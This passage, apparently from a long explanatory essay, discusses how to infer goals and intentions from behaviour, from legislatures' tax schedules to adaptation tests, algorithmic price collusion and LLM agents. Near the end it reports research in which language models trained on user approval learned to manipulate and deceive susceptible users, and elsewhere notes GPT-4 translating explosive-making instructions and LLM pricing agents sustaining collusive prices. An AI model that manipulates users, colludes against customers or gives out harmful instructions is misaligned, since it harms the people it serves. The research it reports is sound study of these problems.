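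Asking legislators what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting those answers requires assumptions about how honest and self-aware the legislators are. We can still infer something about what a legislature wants if we make reasonable assumptions, such as that legislators rarely give up revenue just to make someone poorer, and that they usually believe the reports they commission. Under those assumptions, a negative weight is good evidence of a mistake or of political pressure. But the assumptions come from what we know about people in general, and we couldn't have learned them from the tax rates.

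### When majorities conflict

The legislature may not have a set of wants, although so far we have assumed that it does, even if we can't discover them. For example, a legislature might have three members, Ines, Jonas and Karin, who vote on three proposals. There is no other spending to cut and no other tax to raise, so they can't carry out all three.

| | Leave income tax as it is | Spend more on hospitals | Balance the budget |
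|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jonas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Karin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a consistent position. Ines would borrow to pay for the hospitals, Jonas would do without them, and Karin would raise taxes. But each proposal has majority support, and the proposals can't all be carried out together.

The legislature's decision may then depend on the order of the votes. If it settles tax and hospitals first, it has to borrow. If it settles tax and the budget first, the hospitals get nothing. If it settles hospitals and the budget first, income tax has to go up, although two of the three members oppose this. Suppose the increase would fall on top earners. The last order would then lead an economist who saw only the final tax schedule to infer less concern for top earners than either of the other orders would, even though the members'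 opinions would be the same in all three cases.

The inverse-optimum method can't detect when a tax system has no single aim, because it produces a set of weights for any schedule, including one that resulted from the order of the agenda. Lockwood and Weinzierl acknowledge this, describing their weights as those that would lead to the observed schedule if one policymaker had freely chosen it. They think the weights are useful even if no such policymaker existed, as a measure of how far politics has moved policy from what economists would expect.

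#### List and Pettit on group agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no procedure can turn a group's opinions on connected questions into a complete and consistent set of group opinions if it must also work for any consistent opinions the members might have, count all members equally, and treat every question in the same way.

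*Group Agency* (2011) argues that groups can still have aims of their own if they give up one of these requirements. The book defines an agent as anything that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the two together. A group can meet this definition if it organises itself so that its opinions remain reasonably consistent. It could, for example, treat its earlier decisions as binding when it faces a new question, or vote on the reasons for a decision and accept whatever follows from them. It would then no longer treat all questions alike, because the answers to some would settle others.

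A sceptic might say that the group's aims are just some member's aims. In the example, whichever issues the members vote on first, they end up with a package that one of them wanted from the start. If they vote on tax and hospitals first, the legislature does what Ines would have done, so it seems unnecessary to say that the legislature wanted it too.

A legislature can adopt a policy that every member would reject. Suppose its three members agree to introduce a tax credit if it is affordable, effective and fair, and to vote on each condition separately. Ines thinks the credit is unaffordable, Jonas that it won't work, and Karin that it is unfair, but each thinks it meets the other two conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the legislature introduces the credit, although each member, deciding alone, would have rejected it. List and Pettit think cases like this show why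 we can't treat a group's attitudes as shorthand for its members' attitudes on the same question. They still hold that the group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' attitudes and on how the members have organised themselves, so they don't suppose that the group has a mind separate from its members.

One can accept all of this and still doubt that the legislature *wants* the tax credit, since its members may simply be keeping their agreement to follow the procedure. List and Pettit would answer that individuals, too, are agents largely because they are moved by commitments and revise them when they conflict. This answer should satisfy functionalists, but not anyone who thinks that wanting requires pleasure or displeasure.

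By List and Pettit's standard, a legislature that votes on total spending first and then considers only tax bills that would cover it behaves much like a single agent, but one that adds deductions and surcharges without ever asking whether they serve the same purpose does not. The Swedish schedules come from 42 years in which the members and majorities kept changing, so they probably do not reflect a single set of wants.

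Dutch political parties are better candidates for having aims. When CPB calculates the effects of a party's programme, it stops the party from promising benefits without funding them, so a party that made the same three promises as the majority in the example would have to drop one. A party that revises its programme for this reason is responding to a conflict among its own commitments. But Dutch parties govern in coalitions. Although 92 per cent of the measures in the 2012–2017 coalition agreement had already appeared in election programmes, according to Jacobs and colleagues, a tax schedule assembled from several programmes may serve an objective that none of the parties has.

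Even if a legislature has aims, it need not want what the welfare weights suggest. Its aims are those it has adopted through its procedures, such as paying for hospitals or keeping a promise about tax. It might set a top rate of 75 per cent for one of these reasons without considering how much a pound is worth to a top earner. The weight of −0.8 would then result from the legislature's choice of rate and how people respond to taxes, but the legislature would not have intended that weight, either as an end or as a means.

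## Tests that change the circumstances and watch the response

Forty years of tax rates show what a legislature did in the circumstances it faced. Many aims fit that record because they would all have led to the same rates. If someone could change the circumstances, some of those aims would lead to different choices, and we could start to rule out the ones that didn't match the legislature's response.

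### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had one, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition.

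The most important kind of purposeful behaviour, which they call teleological, uses negative feedback. This means that the distance between a thing and its goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that drifts to the left of a ship turns right. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for such corrections, so they count it as purposeful but not teleological. (They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to square with the snake.)

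The fixed strategy meets this definition surprisingly well. Suppose the goal of the extortionate rule described earlier is to gain three times as much as the opponent. If its user gains less than that in a round, the rule moves her towards defecting, which raises her share. If she gains more, it moves her towards cooperating. The correction is always 1/26 of the error. The four probabilities therefore work as a feedback device, but their goal is the threefold ratio, not the opponent's cooperation. If he always defects, neither player gains anything, so the error is zero and the rule makes no correction.

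The delivery platform fits the definition less well because its software has no target number of deliveries, and so no distance from a goal to reduce. A legislature that raises taxes whenever revenue falls short of the budget fits the definition easily.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to Rosenblueth and colleagues' definitions. Their definition of behaviour includes any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object behaves whenever something moves past it. Taylor also took "correlation" in its ordinary sense of a mutual relationship between two things. Goals are then very easy to find, since a falling stone ends up in a definite relationship with the ground.

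In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections to their earlier paper. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of a car chasing a man down a road if a mechanism were steering instead of a driver. One possible difference would appear if someone crossed the steering cables, so that turning the wheel left sent the car right. A driver who didn't crash first would learn to steer the other way, but a simple homing mechanism would keep steering the wrong way as the error grew.

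### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

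A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not be any bigger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a method that considers only what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent. Such methods also have trouble with very simple choices. Comparing descriptions of the delivery platform as an agent and as a device gave the same odds however long the records were, because both descriptions fitted every choice. Changing the circumstances might distinguish between them.

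Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving right when the cheese is on the right or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

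An experimenter can change the ice, the position of the cheese, or both:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

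A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left after either change and back to the right after both. The experimenter has to keep each change in place for a long series of trials. If she altered the ice for only one trial, the mouse would have no chance to learn about the change, and she could infer nothing about its goal from its choice.

#### Reading off decisions and goals

The procedure treats the mouse's choice, its position and its success in getting cheese as three variables. Each variable has a mechanism that determines its value from whatever influences it. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice, and the ice is part of the mechanism for its position. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds a second fixed, and watches whether the third responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and in the cheese, but the ice doesn't respond to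 changes in the other mechanisms.

She then cuts the links between the variables. For example, a conveyor belt might take the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about, so its choice counts as a decision.

Suppose instead that the mouse's choice works as before, but the mouse has the same chance of getting cheese on either side. If it stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off, so it counts as the goal. This is close to an experimental version of Bentham's distinction between a means and an ultimate aim.

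Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals if its assumptions hold. One is that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way. Another is that an agent never switches between two equally good rules without a reason.

#### Thermostats and trained systems

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat fails the test because it will keep switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together.

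Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. Training adjusts a policy until it earns more reward, and if the environment changes, more training will produce a different policy. Once training ends, the policy is frozen. It may react to what it observes, but it will generally follow the same rule even if its actions begin to have different effects. So the training process is an agent, while the policy it produces usually isn't. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

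If the creating process counts, natural selection seems to pass too. Had the Arctic been brown, selection would probably have favoured brown bears. If colour had made no difference to survival, the bears' colour would not have depended on the ground's. By this reasoning, a polar bear's coat is the result of a decision whose goal is more cubs. Few people besides Dennett would say that anything in natural selection wants cubs. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a system is goal-directed, but it is not enough to show that the system wants something.

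### Applying the test to the three cases

The fixed strategy fails this test, although it succeeds as a feedback device. If the payoffs changed so that the opponent's cooperation was worth nothing to the strategy's user, the strategy would still apply the same four probabilities. Its moves would still depend on what the opponent does, but the rule linking them would not change. The player who chose the strategy might replace it if she learned about the new payoffs, so she and the strategy together may pass, but only while she is following the game.

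A printed tax schedule fails for the same reason. We can test the legislature by supposing that a new way of moving income abroad raises the responsiveness of top incomes from 0.1 to 0.3. In the earlier worked example, this lowered the top rate that raises the most revenue from 77 to 53 per cent. A legislature that taxes top earners for revenue would cut a rate of 75 per cent once it understood the change, while one that wanted them to be poorer might not. If a gas field paid for everything the legislature had planned to buy, and the legislature then lost interest in how taxpayers respond, we could conclude that it had wanted revenue only as a means.

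Nobody can run these experiments on a legislature. Historical events are sometimes rough versions of them, but a country that finds gas may also elect a new government the next spring, which makes it hard to tell which event caused a later change in its laws.

The delivery platform is much easier to experiment on. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar system, which repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and uses the result in making its next choice. The test classifies the choice as a decision and the reward as the goal. We can first change how riders respond to the platform. Suppose the last trains now leave at nine, so extra pay late in the evening attracts hardly anyone, but extra pay at lunchtime works well. Separately, suppose an engineer makes the software count hours online instead of completed orders.

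| Part of the system | Riders stop responding to late pay | The software counts hours, not orders |
|---|---|---|
| This week's bonus scheme | Goes on offering late pay | Stays the same |
| The weekly comparison | Keeps lunchtime schemes, once it has tried some | Keeps schemes that lengthen hours |
| The company | May suggest new kinds of scheme | Restores the old count, if it cares about deliveries |

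The weekly comparison adapts the choice of scheme to the trains, but the comparison itself never adapts. If the constant changes in pay began to drive riders away, so that running trials reduced deliveries, the software would still run one every week unless someone at the company stopped it.

The change in the count helps identify the goal. The software follows whatever number it receives, even when that number is no longer related to customers' dinners. We could confirm this by feeding it invented totals that don't depend on orders. It would then stop responding to changes in how riders react to pay. So the software's goal is the recorded total, and completed orders are a means to it. The company would eventually notice the invented totals and repair the database, which suggests that the total is only a means for the company.

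The test can also reveal influence on people that designers tried to rule out. Some researchers worried that a system that recommends videos or articles might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original views, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work. If the model has learned from past users, it will reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If people became easier or harder to influence, the model's predictions would then change, and so would the system's recommendations.

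### A formal definition of intention

A system that adapts to achieve one result can also produce several others. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell which results the system intends. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, staying indoors would be just as good for her, so by this test she intends their growth.

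In the simplest case, the condition is

U(chosen action) ≤ U(other action, with the outcome guaranteed),

where U is the agent's expected utility, the average value of the results by the agent's own standards. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. If the money were going to arrive anyway, he would leave the garage alone.

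The condition needs refining because people often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues therefore let a set of outcomes meet the condition together, provided no smaller part of the set would meet it. This proviso excludes the newsletter the charity also sends her. They add a similar restriction on circumstances. A spy who signals to enemy submarines intends to send them into a minefield, but if his signal is lost and the submarines pick that direction by chance, he doesn't intentionally cause them to go there.

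An agent's intentions depend on what it believes about the world. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

#### The debt to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

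The definition builds on one that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. They compared what an agent did with the alternatives, and asked whether fixing a variable's value would make an alternative just as good. This identifies which variables the agent intends to influence. For example, it can identify that a robotic surgeon intends to influence whether a patient lives, but it doesn't show whether the surgeon intends the patient to live or die.

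Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added that an agent intends a particular outcome only if that outcome is possible and is the best one available to the agent. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender that earns a reward when its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which gives the recommender its highest reward even though it can't influence this. Under the older definition, the recommender only intends the user to watch when he is asleep, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition, it only intends this when its recommendations affect whether he watches.

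#### Learning agents and language models

We usually can't examine an AI system's picture of the world directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intent. It is based on the adaptation test, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system responds optimally to every change and departs from its usual policy only when doing so is strictly better.

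They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One AI system had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another system, trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. Because testing every combination of outcomes was impractical, the first result supports only a slightly weaker conclusion, that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

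Both systems were frozen after training, so they would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Ward and colleagues admit such systems may not strictly be agents, but think the definition is still useful in practice.

They also tried the definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another test, the model had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It stopped trying if the user mentioned a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple. When the user had to say "monkey" before "banana", the model first tried to get the user to say "monkey" as a means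 to that goal, then moved on to "banana".

These are individual demonstrations, and a language model's answer can depend on small details of wording, which can make the results misleading. In one case, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make it. Perhaps the model had not connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or perhaps the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. To test for intention, an experimenter has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that affects the answer, which is hard when the model is so sensitive to wording.

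### Does the platform intend long hours?

Suppose half the riders work under a late scheme and half under a rival scheme. The late scheme brings in 10,400 orders a week by keeping its riders out longer, while the rival brings in 10,000. Ignoring chance differences between the halves, we can guarantee one of the late scheme's results at a time under the rival, either the 10,400 orders or the longer hours.

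| What the rival scheme is also guaranteed to bring | Orders under the late scheme | Orders under the rival | Is the rival now as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 10,400 | 10,000 | No |
| As many orders | 10,400 | 10,400 | Yes |
| Equally long hours | 10,400 | 10,400 | Yes |
| Equally tired riders, with no change in hours | 10,400 | 10,000 | No |

If the orders were guaranteed, the software would have no reason to choose the late scheme, so it doesn't favour long hours for their own sake. A company that wanted to keep riders too busy to work for a competitor might still choose it.

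In the third row, the hours are guaranteed, so the rival scheme produces just as many orders and the late scheme no longer wins reliably. By the behavioural definition, the software therefore intends the long hours as a means, though not the tiredness. This conflicts with the earlier conclusion that the hours play no part in its decision.

The definition based on the agent's own picture of the world gives a different answer. If the software has such a picture at all, it includes two schemes and two totals but no hours, so the software can't intend the hours, though a manager who knows why the late scheme works can. This answer fits ordinary ideas of intention better, because the behavioural definition would also imply that natural selection "intends" polar bears to blend into the ice, since selection would no longer favour white fur if every bear blended in whatever its colour. In such cases,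 the behavioural definition detects selection for a property. The proof that the two definitions agree doesn't apply to the software, which is far from responding optimally to every change and could never try free meals, for instance.

### What the tests assume

The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the goal if accuracy is left out. They accept that decisions and goals depend on the choice of variables in this way. On the platform, an experimenter who leaves out the recorded total will find that the software's goal is completed orders, and won't discover that the software would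 follow a faulty database.

The tests also assume that the system learns of the change. We can tell a person about it, but the platform has to detect it from weekly counts, which may point to the wrong scheme one week in four. If the trains stopped early for only a fortnight, the software might not adapt. A legislature may take years to notice that top earners are moving their income abroad. A failure to adapt can therefore mean that a system lacks the goal, that it hasn't detected the change, or that it can't work out what to do. We can rule out the last possibility by assuming that agents respond optimally, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't derive this kind of assumption about planners from behaviour alone.

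### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem by adding a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they choose at the same time. Each choice depends on the other, so we can't calculate the probabilities by starting with one mouse and working forwards. If the mice are competing, letting one go first doesn't remove the difficulty, because when the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

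One solution from game theory is to look for a Nash equilibrium between the mice's rules. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and requires assumptions about whether the mice are competing and what they know. Another approach is to give each mouse a model of the other, which may include a model of the first mouse, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to measure.

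They object to MacDermott and colleagues' score, and the objection has less force against the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues allow decision rules to depend on each other, and their procedure changes one mechanism while holding the other party's rule fixed. However, they assume that the parties reach an equilibrium and that only one exists, whereas repeated games often have many. If two players switch equilibria after the payoffs change, their new behaviour need not reveal anything new about what either wants.

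Incentive designers always work through others' responses. How seriously this problem affects the test depends on whether those others also influence the designer. The fixed strategy never changes its rule in response to its opponent, so the opponent faces an ordinary problem with a best answer. A single taxpayer can't expect to change the tax schedule by working less, and one rider in a thousand has almost no effect on which bonus wins. In these cases, we can work out how people respond to each possible offer and then test the designer separately.

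The problem becomes serious when the respondents are few or organised. Suppose the riders agree to log off whenever their half has the stingier scheme. The generous scheme will win every week, and the riders will have started to set incentives for the software. An experimenter who then changes the bonuses will see the combined effect of the riders' plan and the software's rule. She could still separate the two in a simulation by holding the riders' behaviour fixed, but she could hardly do that in a real city.

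Kenton and colleagues describe a related case that their own procedure gets wrong. The first party's choice affects only the second party's payoff, while the second party's choice affects both payoffs. The first party can still benefit from choosing its rule well, because the second will adapt to that rule. The procedure follows only the effects of the choice itself, so it doesn't identify the first party as an agent. It can trace how a bonus affects the platform, because riders see the bonus before they decide whether to work. But someone who sets an extortionate rule profits largely from how her opponent adapts to the rule as a whole, so the procedure could miss her even if she planned every step.

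## Experiments on learning systems that shape others' choices

If two shops both use software that learns what to charge, each program affects which prices are profitable for the other. A program that answers a price cut with one of its own makes price cuts less profitable for its rival, which may then learn to stop. Researchers can let such programs compete for millions of rounds in a simulated market, then switch off the learning and change a single price to see how the programs respond. This avoids much of the trouble with the two mice, because the researchers can hold one program fixed while they test the other.

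### Programs that answer a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later studies repeat or dispute. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each round both picked one of 15 prices at the same moment. In this market, two firms would earn roughly the following profits per round:

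| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would set | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A cuts its price to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain in that round by changing its price alone. From the monopoly price, A gains 0.07 by undercutting B. But if the cut leads to even one round at competitive prices before both firms raise them again, A loses 0.11 in that round, which is more than it gained.

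The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from charging each price after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. With 225 pairs and 15 prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After every round, the program updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

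Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the value of profit in the next round compared with profit now. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. The formula has no term for price wars or cooperation.

The programs usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle down. By then, their profits were on average 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. It was much lower when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits, conditions in which threats of retaliation shouldn't work.

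High prices alone don't prove that the programs had learned a strategy, since they might just not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let both continue as before. The rival cut its price in the next round, to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78, for example. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically cost the program 3 or 4 per cent of its future profits.

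They concluded that the programs had learned a reward-punishment scheme, in which each keeps its price high because the other would retaliate against a cut. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. They argued that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if the prices were just drifting back to where they had been.

### Strategy or artefact?

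A follow-up by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), distinguished genuine collusion, sustained by punishment, from spurious collusion, in which programs miss a chance to earn more. Its simulations used programs with no memory that sold identical products costing 1 to make. Programs that explored at random almost always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that started with unrealistically high estimates for every price settled on much higher prices. Such a program tries another price whenever the current one earns less than estimated, and it can stop exploring before it learns that undercutting would earn more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study, describes how Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices in a similar way, and classes this as spurious too.

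The forced price cut was supposed to distinguish the two kinds, but Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow when a program raises its price. A seller who wanted high prices would have no obvious reason to retaliate against a rival for charging more. Calvano and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of the paper that some textbook strategies punish departures in either direction, though they found it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin also report that programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from those, which is hard to explain by an aim of keeping profits high.

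In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) audited this much more thoroughly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched off the learning, and confirmed the original pattern. When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both programs returned to their old prices or price cycle in 1,006. Forcing one program to raise its price also made the rival cut its price in 960 pairs.

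In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 possible combinations of prices eventually led back to the same point. The return of prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs have a scheme for dealing with cuts, just as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl whichever way it is pushed. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it to mean that the programs reliably restart cooperation. Their point about small cuts is less persuasive if nearly all routes back pass through low prices.

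If each program had learned to punish undercutting, it should be able to do so against an unfamiliar opponent. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched programs from different training runs, an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs also undercut a hand-written opponent that cooperates until it is undercut and then retaliates forever. They could have stored a proper punishment rule, since hand-written ones fit into the same table, but they had not learned one.

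The audit also undermines the claim that the programs deter each other from cutting prices. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the original test. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible series of prices against each partner and found that it raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs kept prices high because they never tried these more profitable series.

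This figure is surprisingly large, because Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their pairs were already playing best replies to each other and that the average loss was only 0.2 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the training. The newer programs trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, whereas the original ones continued until their strategies had been stable for 100,000 rounds. The audit includes only five pairs trained in the original way. It does not dispute the earlier figures, but objects to calling the pattern a punishment scheme.

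A much simpler rule can also make cooperation drop and then return. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies a stylised market in which the most successful algorithms learn win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that drove score-fixers to extinction in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players who follow this rule are cooperating, and an experimenter forces one of them to defect. The other player does badly and switches to defection, while the defector repeats the move that worked. Both now defect and do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. Each player is only repeating what worked and changing what didn't, though an observer might call the sequence punishment followed by forgiveness.

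A price cut is a punishment in the full sense only if the program makes it in order to stop the rival from undercutting. The evidence that programs do this is now weak. After a forced cut, a program just charges the price that its table rates highest in that situation, and the ratings come from training with one particular partner. Customers pay too much whether or not the price cut is a punishment in this sense.

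### Language models as price setters

Few shops could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for their software to learn, but language models can start at once because they take instructions in ordinary words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 compete in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

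Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other stated that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were substantially higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. When the researchers tried the first version on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

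The models' notes suggest that avoiding price wars was a motive. Among 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, its price was on average 0.039 higher, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost exactly as much. The swap also erased the model's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

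The experiment shows that what the models wrote influenced what they charged, but not that they wanted to avoid a price war. A note such as "avoid drastic price drops" is also an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions would probably respond the same way if the shopkeeper had written it. The larger aim of long-run profit came from the user. It remains unexplained why the models went from "maximise profit" to writing about the risk of price wars, and Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training is responsible.

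The models didn't always choose well, either. When a model with the first instructions faced one with the second, the second charged less and earned more. Telling both models to prefer profit sooner barely changed average prices (1.685 instead of 1.689), and price wars came up more often in the notes, even though a rational seller who cares less about the future should have less to fear from retaliation.

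*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patience does affect prices when the instructions specify how much to value the future. Two patient language models settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level, while impatient ones priced competitively. The markup was 36 per cent with three patient models, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. A language model paired with a Q-learning program didn't sustain high prices within 1,000 rounds. If prices follow the stated level of patience, it is easier to see the models as acting on the goal in their instructions, although that goal was originally the user's.

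Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that a model's pricing can depend heavily on how a firm connects it to the market. They used a harsher market, in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Models that set a price every round, using the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Models that received only a summary, and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. So "the model wants high prices" may be true of one deployment and false of another, even with the same underlying language model. Here too, a verdict about aims depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

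In some mixed markets, one model posted a high price, and its rival learned to charge a little less. The first model then briefly lowered its price to win the customers before raising it again. A person who did this would probably be baiting the rival on purpose. But Bichler and colleagues explained another profitable behaviour, undercutting slower learners, with a short search procedure. The procedure keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts some weight to prices that recently did well, and rarely tries higher ones. They haven't explained the apparent baiting this way, so a plan is still a possible explanation.

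A simple program called UCB, which learned only from its own profits, also kept prices near the ceiling when it played against a copy of itself, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest allowed price. UCB has no notes to read and doesn't use the rival's prices, so high prices are poor evidence even that a program is responding to its rival.

### Training on users' approval

A shop's pricing program affects what its rival finds profitable, while a chatbot can affect what its users want to do. If developers train a chatbot on its users' approval, it may learn to influence them in ways that earn more approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom would approve of harmful or dishonest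 answers. In one setting, the model acted as a kind of therapist, and a susceptible user might reward it for encouraging a destructive habit.

The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Williams and Carroll then made susceptible users rare, so that a model that treated everyone alike would do best by behaving well. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and treat them differently, while behaving appropriately with the rest.

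To see why, suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80 per cent of the time and bad advice 10 per cent, while susceptible users approve of good advice 50 per cent of the time and bad advice 90 per cent. These approval rates are invented, but the 2 per cent comes from the experiment.

| How the model behaves | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 50 = 79.4% |
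| Bad advice for everyone | 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 11.6% |
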